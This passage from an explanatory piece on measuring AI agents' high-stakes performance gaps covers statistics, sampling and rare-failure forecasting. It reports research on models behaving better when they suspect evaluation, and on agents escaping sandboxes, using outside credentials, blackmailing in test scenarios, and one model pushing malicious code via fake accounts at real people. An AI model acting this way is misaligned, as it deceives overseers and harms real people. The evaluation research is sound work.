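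Fraile Navarro and colleagues came closest to testing an effect on new cases, but they varied answer format rather than stakes. On an asthma case they had written, three models each recommended emergency care in at most six of 25 runs when they had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when they answered freely. This effect of more than 75 percentage points reversed on the original emergency vignettes, where a partly different set of models did better when choosing a letter.

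An analyst could use Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's data for a first test of whether models' gaps persist across scenarios. The analyst would split the 18 base scenarios in half, calculate each model's gap in both halves and correlate the two sets of gaps. With only 12 models, the correlation would have to exceed about .58 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test could detect only strong persistence.

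## Does a gap found in tests hold in real use?

A gap that recurs on every new set of scenarios may still be absent from real use, because all of the scenarios may look like tests. High stakes can increase evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it is very hard to get models to do anything concerning without some drama or other unnatural element in the scenario. If a model suspects a test more often when the stakes are high, and behaves differently when it does, the measured gap combines the effect of the stakes with the effect of suspecting a test.

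### Stakes and apparent realism

The table gives invented success rates for an agent that is more careful when it suspects a test.

| | Looks real | Looks like a test |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 95% | 96% |
| High stakes | 85% | 94% |

The firm wants to know the gap between realistic high-stakes and low-stakes cases, which is −10 points. If both versions of a tester's scenarios look artificial, the measured gap is −2 points. Often only the high-stakes version looks artificial, because a ruinous refund is a less ordinary request than a small one. The tester then compares 94% on the high-stakes version with 95% on the low-stakes version and finds a gap of −1 point, because the stakes lower the score by 10 points and the suspicion of a test raises it by 9.

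Real use mostly provides low-stakes cases that look real. Tests provide more low-stakes cases, some of which look real, but their high-stakes cases look like tests. Hardly any data come from high-stakes cases that look real, which are the ones people worry about.

In practice, a model recognises only some of the scenarios. If recognition has the same effect wherever it occurs within a level of stakes,

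test gap = realistic gap + (q₁ × e₁) − (q₂ × e₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of high-stakes and low-stakes cases that the model recognises as tests, and e₁ and e₂ are the effects of recognition on its success rate. With shares of 80% and 20%, the test gap is −10 + 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1, or −3 points. If recognition lowered success in serious cases by 9 points instead of raising it, the same test would give −17.4. A larger test would only estimate the wrong number more precisely.

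Adding realistic detail may not stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that this awareness in several open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Convincing company emails would then do little to disguise a test if nobody would give its task to an AI model.

A test can mislead even when the model does not suspect it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in a realistic test and is then deployed in a different security role. Its behavior in the test may be a poor guide to its behavior in that role.

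### Safer behaviour under suspicion

A common worry is that a model will behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this in 17 models. Each model received 313 forbidden requests under eight conditions with different clues that it was being evaluated, for 42,568 responses in total. Models that recognised the evaluation more often also tended to give more safe responses.

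Fan and colleagues tested whether recognition caused the change by inserting a statement into the models' reasoning that an evaluation was under way. The average safety rate rose by 33%, and QwQ-32B's rose from 9% to 98%. This is good evidence that the idea of an evaluation can change behaviour, but the inserted statement probably has a stronger effect than when a model raises the possibility by itself. The requests were also plainly harmful, so a model that recognised the test could easily work out which answer would pass.

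*WARP* studied agents that use a web browser and may encounter malicious instructions hidden in a page. On one of its four benchmarks, telling the agent that it was being evaluated lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. An equally long message about something else did not lower it, so the message's length can't explain the effect.

### Worse behaviour under suspicion

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, found a change in the opposite direction. They had a model rewrite each of 371 role-playing prompts seven times to look more like a real request. They kept the version that scored as most realistic on a probe, which estimates from a model's internal activity how realistic a prompt seems. Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts, and AI judges classified the answers as honest, deceptive or refusals.

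After the prompts were rewritten, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, and honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Deception fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B (95% interval 34 to 45) but by only 3 for the smallest model, whose interval included zero. These models therefore looked less honest in the test than they would on more natural prompts.

The rewriting may have changed more than the realism, though. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads false rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on undermining a colleague. A model that lies in response to the original is following its role, whereas declining the rewritten request means refusing to help with a harmful plan. The probe also still classified about three-quarters of the rewritten prompts as test-like. The study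 shows that the form of a prompt can strongly affect measured honesty, but it is weaker evidence that suspicion of a test caused the difference.

A Google DeepMind team examined the Gemini model's reasoning in three sets of test environments. In one, the model can falsify patient records to pass an audit, and in another it can blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. When Gemini clearly reasoned that the situation was contrived, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. It behaved better when it thought the situation was a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The team points out that this is a correlation, so the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour.

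The most direct comparison of tests with real use is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compares how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures for a test of whether agents respect warnings. The researchers matched this test with anonymised records from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

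The matching was approximate, so the real situations may have been easier. But the difference is large enough to matter when measuring a gap of 5 or 10 points. The difference also varied by 27 points between models, so two models with equal test scores could behave quite differently in use.

### What the model thinks the test is for

The studies conflict less if results depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, agents that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told agents about the test. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and naming the wrong one substantially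 lowered it.

This may also explain why a cue that helped the browser agents in *WARP* could hurt the coding agents. An agent that suspects a trap has reason to ignore any instructions it finds along the way, which protects it against an attacker's text but also makes it miss genuine warnings.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in the model Qwen3-32B. When the model treated a request as a test of ability in its reasoning, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of safety. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a Microsoft study, Abdelnabi and Salem changed the internal activity of several reasoning models to make them more or less aware of being tested. The effect on safety was significant but differed between models.

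A tester therefore can't correct a gap by subtracting a standard allowance for the model's awareness of being tested. Even whether to add or subtract may depend on the model and on what the scenario seems to test.

### When nearly every case arouses suspicion

One possible remedy is to compare the responses in which a model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't, but this is becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). At that rate, only four responses in 100 would be left to compare with the rest, and those four might come from unusual scenarios.

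A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic uses a stricter measure that combines readings of the model's internal activity with an AI judge, and counts only transcripts in which awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to correct the results.

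Models may also act on an unstated suspicion that they are being tested, so responses that show no suspicion may still be influenced by it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it thought its tests could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

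### Which published differences carry information

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports more than 1,800 scenarios and how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals for 1,800 independent scenarios. The last column assumes that the scenarios are so similar that they contain only as much information as 180 independent ones.

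| Model | Rate | Interval, 1,800 independent scenarios | Interval, equivalent of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4–4.0% | 1.4–6.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6–4.2% | 1.5–7.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2–6.2% | 2.7–9.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19.2–22.9% | 15.7–27.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36.8–41.3% | 32.2–46.3% |

The 0.2-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.6 points even if every scenario is independent. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model. The 2-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 is about three standard errors with 1,800 independent scenarios but only about one with 180, so the strength of the evidence depends on how varied the scenarios are. The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is far too large to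 be due to chance in either case.

That drop could still have more than one cause. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or evaluation awareness.

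As a rough calculation, suppose that Mythos 5.2 never breaks the rules when suspicion of being tested guides its choices, and otherwise breaks them as often as Mythos 5 did. Suspicion would then have to guide its choices in 92% of scenarios to lower the rate from 39% to 3.1%. In Anthropic's behavioural tests it did so in 43%, which would lower the rate only to about 22%. The 43% comes from different scenarios, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that training accounts for a good part of the improvement.

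These rates don't measure a high-stakes gap, because there is no matching set of low-stakes scenarios. They also don't predict how often this behavior would occur in ordinary use, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, and users rarely set such tasks. For Mythos 5.1, the sandbox rate was 21%, while Anthropic reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the monitored completions were mostly not opportunities to break out of anything, and one sandbox scenario may involve many completions.

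### Incidents without a denominator

Some of the doubts about staged scenarios don't apply to real incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases show that such behaviour happens, and their details can help developers design safeguards and new tests.

The cases a company discloses can't show how often the behavior happens. Nineteen cases in 10,000 agent runs would be about one in 500, while 19 in 100 million would be about one in five million. The count also depends on how hard the company looked and what it chose to publish, so a rise from one month to the next might reflect better monitoring. OpenAI has warned that cases it disclosed came from different models and conditions, so they can't establish an overall frequency, according to Astera's *Модель OpenAI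 сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*.

To show that agents misbehave more when much is at stake, an analyst would need the number of high-stakes and routine runs, and the number of failures in each. Serious failures are also more likely to be noticed and reported. If agents failed equally often in both kinds of run, but the company disclosed half of the failures in high-stakes runs and 1% of those in routine runs, the failure rate calculated from published cases would be 50 times as high for high-stakes runs as for routine ones.

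An incident rate is useful only if its denominator counts the right cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the model might have had internet access, and found three of the incidents, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had initially missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an incident. The 141,000 transcripts are therefore a much better denominator for judging how a model behaves when it can do serious harm, though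 they include runs in which the model may never have reached the internet.

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models cybersecurity challenges with internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The other six models together had one such run out of 79. A split this uneven would very rarely happen by chance, even allowing for the choice of the worst of seven models. But the runs used only two simulated networks, so they are weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave in a different kind of task.

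### When a model takes reality for a test

In the most serious of those runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press a real person to approve it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

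AISI then changed the scenario description to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate didn't fall. The experiment comes close to the missing comparison in the table of stakes and apparent realism, because it raises the real harm at stake while telling the model that the case is real. But the model could still disbelieve this, and often did. The experiment therefore shows that the evidence of reality failed to restrain Mythos 5, but not what the model would do if it were convinced.

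Google DeepMind's team advises caution before calling a model misaligned because of what it did in an obviously fictional scenario, since it may have been playing along. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. Both positions are reasonable, but the first concerns what the model intends and the second concerns how dangerous it is. A model that plays along with fiction may have no wish to harm anyone, but it is still dangerous if it mistakes real cases for fiction. The Codex records suggest that models do sometimes mistake real work for a test.

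### What records of real use would add

Records of real use can show the total number of cases, which is needed to calculate a failure rate and which incident reports lack. They can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed.

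A developer can use such records before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, used those rates as forecasts, and compared them with what happened after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

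For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in seven of 13, which is close to chance. In the replayed conversations, the models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as in real use. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the true ones, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. This was for a fault called calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in use.

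Serious cases are still rare among replayed conversations. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain only about 50 with signs of suicidal thinking. But these would be real cases, so a developer could test several models on the same cases without having to write fictional ones.

Usage records are also incomplete. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the records can't show what the model would have done next. If safeguards are stricter in serious cases, the records will understate failures in those cases and make a negative gap look smaller.

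A test can be useful even when its success rates differ from those in real use. All six models in OpenAI's test of respecting warnings did worse in the test than in real use, but those that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Six models are too few to show that such a ranking is dependable, and this one covers only overall success on one kind of task. No comparable study has yet checked whether the models with the largest high-stakes gaps in tests also have the largest gaps in real use.

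## How should a gap be measured when serious cases are rare?

The firm's 40 serious requests were the ones that happened to arrive. A tester who plans the measurement can learn more from the same effort, and the first steps take almost no work.

### Setting the rules first

Before looking at results, the tester should write down which cases count as high-stakes, which baseline to subtract, what counts as a success and whether to use percentage points or log-odds. Two definitions, three baselines and two scales allow 12 gaps, and someone who sees all 12 before choosing can usually find an impressive one. The definition of high-stakes should use only facts known before the model responded, such as the amount of money involved. If the firm called a request serious because it ended in a large loss, the high-stakes group would consist of failures and every agent would have a negative gap.

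The plan should also set the number of cases. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied how extreme language models' most toxic outputs are. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise a measure of extremeness by 0.28, almost three times the smallest change Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot's estimates used only the top 5% of scores, which gave 100 outputs per condition instead of the minimum of 500 that Zhou's protocol required.

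A tester can still stop early to save money if the plan includes the stopping rule. Stopping as soon as the gap looks large would exaggerate its size. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks stopping rules by comparing each shortened run with the full 2,000 trials.

### Finding serious cases in ordinary traffic

If 2% of requests are serious, someone has to read about 50 to find each one. A classifier can narrow the search. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers called probes to recognise high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity. Because the model has already produced that activity while answering the user, a probe needs about a millionth as much computation as a separate language model of similar accuracy.

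The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training examples, meaning that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

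The test sets were half high-stakes, and the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations. In such a set, 98% of the conversations flagged at that threshold are high-stakes. That share falls to 47% if only 2% of all conversations are high-stakes. It falls to 6% if 0.15% are, which is the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who express suicidal intent, according to Platformer. When 47% of flagged conversations are high-stakes, a true gap of −10 points would look like −4.7 points if nobody removed the false alarms.

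Reviewers can discard false alarms, but they never see the cases the classifier missed, and those may differ from the ones it caught. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and humour sometimes lowered its scores for serious content. If the agent also misses serious content in jokes, testing it only on cases the probe catches will overstate its performance. The tester also has to review some low-scoring requests.

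### Oversampling and reweighting

Suppose the firm's classifier sorts 100,000 requests into three groups by score. Reviewers read a random sample from each group, taking a larger share where serious requests are more common, and grade how the agent handled every serious request they find. Each graded request gets a weight equal to the number of requests in its group divided by the number reviewed in that group.

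| Classifier score | Requests | Reviewed | Weight | Serious requests found | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 200 | 160 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 900 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Low | 80,000 | 1,600 | 50 | 4 | 4 |

The agent handled 200 of the 244 serious requests correctly, or 82%. But requests with high scores are heavily overrepresented, and the agent did worst on those. Counting each request by its weight gives

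(5 × 160 + 20 × 36 + 50 × 4) / (5 × 200 + 20 × 40 + 50 × 4) = 1,720 / 2,000 = 86%

With a routine success rate of 95%, the gap is −9 points instead of −13. Its standard error is about 2.8 points. A random sample of 2,900 requests would have included only about 58 serious ones, and the gap's standard error would have been about 4.6 points.

The weights also show which results could change the estimate most. Each of the four serious requests in the low-scoring group has a weight of 50, so a single failure among them would have lowered the success rate by 2.5 points. If the firm can review more requests, many of them should come from the middle and low groups.

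Reweighting works only if the tester knows each case's chance of selection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes mental-health tests built around cases that earlier models had not handled ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Reweighting can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely a given conversation was to enter the test. The tests are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often either will fail.

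Many testers would use a language model to grade the responses. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from such a judge's scores. A common correction is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on a random subset

Suppose the judge accepts 87% of all responses. If it also accepts 87% of a random subset, but people accept only 82% of that subset, the corrected rate for all responses is 82%. The tester needs separate subsets for serious and routine cases, because a judge that is stricter when the stakes are high creates a gap that doesn't come from the responses. A judge that is equally lenient in both leaves the gap unchanged.

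### More scenarios or more responses

Real traffic can't separate the effect of the stakes from the difficulty of the cases, so the tester will also want matched pairs. The budget then has to cover both writing new pairs and collecting more responses to each. With k pairs and m responses to each version,

(standard error of the average gap)² = δ²/k + 2u²/(km)

δ is the standard deviation of the true gap across scenarios, and u is the typical variation between responses to the same version. More responses per version reduce only the second term, while more pairs reduce both.

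Suppose δ is 20 points and u is 25 points.

| Pairs | Responses to each version | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 20 | unlimited | 4.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 3.6 |

Doubling the number of pairs helps far more than an unlimited number of extra responses. Responses are usually much cheaper, though, so one per version is rarely the best choice. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number is

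m = √[(cost of writing a pair / cost of one response to each version) × 2u²/δ²]

If a pair costs $100 to write, and collecting and grading one response to each version costs $4, m is about 9. Beyond that, money is better spent on writing more pairs than on collecting further responses.

Repeated responses can also reveal failures that the first few missed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) considers how to choose which already-tested prompts to sample further for this purpose. This helps a developer who wants to fix a model, but the failures found this way can't be used to estimate the average failure rate unless the tester reweights them.

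Scenarios may not be the only thing to vary. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. When they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, the rankings had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. When they ranked the models themselves, the reliability was only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. In simplified form, the error in a ranking of models is

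error variance = (model–task variation)/tasks + (model–scaffold variation)/scaffolds + remaining variation/(tasks × scaffolds)

Adding more tasks does not change the second term. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1 when the benchmarks use so few scaffolds. For rankings across varied tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

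They studied overall scores, not gaps, but the same reasoning applies to gaps. The firm uses one agent with one scaffold, so it can keep the scaffold fixed. Anyone claiming that a model gets worse under high stakes, whatever software surrounds it, has to test it with several scaffolds.

### Keeping some scenarios in reserve

Before testing begins, the tester should set aside a random share of the scenarios. Suppose 12 models are tested on 40 matched pairs, and the worst has a gap of −18 points. That figure is probably exaggerated because it was the worst of 12. If the same model has a gap of −8 on 20 reserved pairs, −8 is an unbiased estimate, although a noisier one. The reserved pairs no longer give an unbiased estimate once a developer has used them to choose or change a model.

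If many models take the test, correlating their gaps on two random halves of the scenarios shows whether the differences between them persist. The result understates the reliability of the whole test, since each half has fewer scenarios. The usual correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, is

reliability of the whole test = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.3 implies a reliability of 0.46.

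### Estimating the average and the spreads together

So far, each quantity has had its own calculation. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates them all at once from the individual responses. For gaps, it could take this form:

log-odds of success = AI model's ability + scenario's easiness + stakes effect

stakes effect = average gap + AI model's deviation + scenario's deviation (zero in low-stakes versions)

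The analysis treats each AI model's deviation from the average gap as a draw from one bell curve, and each scenario's deviation as a draw from another. It estimates the width of each curve along with the average gap. The width of the AI models' curve determines how far each model's estimated gap shrinks towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it lies between treating every AI model separately and assuming that all have the same gap.

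Suppose 12 agents take the same 40 matched pairs. Their measured gaps average −6 points with a variance of 45, of which 32 comes from chance specific to each agent. The remaining 13 is the variance of the true gaps, so a measured gap of −18 points shrinks toward the average, to about −9.5.

The average gap is less certain than the number of agents suggests, because all 12 agents faced the same 40 scenarios. If high stakes happened to do unusual harm in those scenarios, every agent's measured gap would be too negative. Treating the agents as independent evidence gives a standard error of √(45/12), or 1.9 points, and an interval for the average gap of about −10 to −2. If the part of the gap that the agents share has a standard deviation of 20 points across scenarios, the standard error rises to √(20²/40 + 45/12), or 3.7 points. The interval then runs from about −13 to +1, so the average gap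 may be zero.

A Bayesian version also allows for uncertainty about the spreads. It starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. It then draws thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that fit both the prior and the data. With only 12 agents, the variance estimated at 13 could easily be nearly zero or more than twice as large, and the intervals reflect this uncertainty.

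The UK AI Security Institute built *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) for hierarchical analyses of data in which repeated responses belong to questions, questions to topics, and topics to broader domains. It is designed to handle evaluations with fewer than 20 data points as well as larger ones. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains' rates.

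Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The midpoint assumes that the two domains are equally informative about a wider set of domains. A firm whose customers mostly need reasoning should instead weight each domain's rate by its share of the firm's traffic.

Four AI models attempted GAIA, a set of tasks for agents, with ten repeats per task. Many tasks were solved either every time or never. UK AISI's *HiBayES* page reports that a statistical model that allowed for this variation between tasks fitted the data better than one that treated the repeats as independent.

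The prior needs care when serious cases are few. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior assumed that success rates in different domains differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but the measured rates differed by about 1.8. Thousands of questions were enough to outweigh that assumption, but 40 serious cases would not be. With a spread of 0.1, the analysis would keep only about 5% of the difference observed in those cases. A tester should therefore repeat the analysis with several plausible priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

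The other detail is how to decide that two performances are equal. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. But a small sample produces a wide interval, which easily contains a narrow one. If the firm's agent had handled 38 of 40 serious requests correctly, its interval would run from about 84% to 99% and would contain the whole interval for routine requests. Under this rule, the two rates would count as equivalent, although the true gap could be as bad as −11 points. Zhou's rule is safer because it requires the entire interval for the difference to lie within a tolerance fixed in advance.

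### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Jones and colleagues forecast them from the queries that come closest to failing. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives the harmful response. This may be one in a million for a query that has never produced a failure. They then convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries.

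In practice, −ln p for the riskiest query falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it falls by a third:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

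Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of harmful output from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires many responses to each query.

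The method assumes that the queries in use resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Schwarzer and Niekum show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) how the method can fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use will contain about 100. If these prompts work differently from the others, the line gives no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested 11 models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and for every one the method underestimated how likely the model was to begin its response with an offensive word.

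High-stakes cases may be this kind of rare input. A line fitted to routine requests could badly underestimate the worst failures in serious ones, so a tester should make the forecast from a sample of serious requests. Even then, the forecast depends on about ten data points. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that extreme value methods in general use only a small part of the sample.

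Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. It is unknown whether it would work as well for failures nobody has thought to train on.

Other researchers make rare failures more frequent and then correct for it, much as the firm oversampled requests with high scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes drawing responses from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weighting each by how likely the original model is to produce it. This method estimated probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas an ordinary sample of that size would contain no failure 95% of the time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and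 colleagues (2026) do without a second model by devoting more of the sampling to partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, divide a rare event into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a very long response, and one in ten of those prompts produces an even longer one, the probability of the even longer response is 1 in 100. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. A search for rare failures can also miss them entirely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that one search method often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and therefore estimates their probability as zero.

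### When a small estimate still justifies more testing

Researchers disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates deserve more attention. Luettgau and colleagues warn that analyses without partial pooling overestimate effects and lead to overconfident conclusions. Jones and colleagues worry more about underestimates, because these give developers "a false sense of security". Shrinkage minimises the average error, weighting both kinds equally, but overlooking a dangerous agent may be far worse than investigating a harmless one.

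The firm can respect both concerns by keeping costs out of the estimate and using them when it decides what to do. Its agent's measured gap was −10 points, which shrinks to −2.2 if true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points around zero. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Suppose the firm expects 1,000 serious requests next year and each failure costs $20,000. Human review costs $1,000 per request and brings the failure rate back to the routine 5%.

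Reviewing every serious request would cost $1 million. Each point of gap means ten extra failures, which together cost $200,000, so review is worthwhile only if the gap is worse than −5 points. If the raw estimate of −10 is right, review would prevent $2 million in losses. If the shrunken estimate of −2.2 is right, it would prevent only $440,000, so if the firm had to decide today, it should use the shrunken estimate and not pay for review.

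But there is a 14% chance that the true gap is worse than −5 points, and if it is, it averages about −6.4. Knowing the true gap would then save the firm about $270,000, so perfect information is worth roughly $39,000 now. Testing the agent on 160 new serious cases would provide only part of that information. The decision would change if the agent failed about 20 or more of them, which has a 7% chance of happening. Averaged over all possible results, the test is worth about $12,000. If it costs $50 a case, or $8,000 in total, the firm should run it, even though its best estimate of the gap is small and the test probably won't change the decision.

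If failures cost more, the firm would not need to wait. At $100,000 per failure, review would pay for itself at a gap of −1 point, and the firm should start immediately based on the shrunken estimate.

There is still a good argument for more caution. The calculation assumes that true gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, which makes very bad agents almost impossible. If a few agents have gaps of −20, the chance of a costly mistake is higher than 14%. The calculation also assumes that ten failures are ten times as bad as one. If several failures together could bankrupt the firm or kill someone, the average loss is no longer enough to guide the decision, and the firm should set a limit on the risk it will accept.

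### What a report of a gap should state

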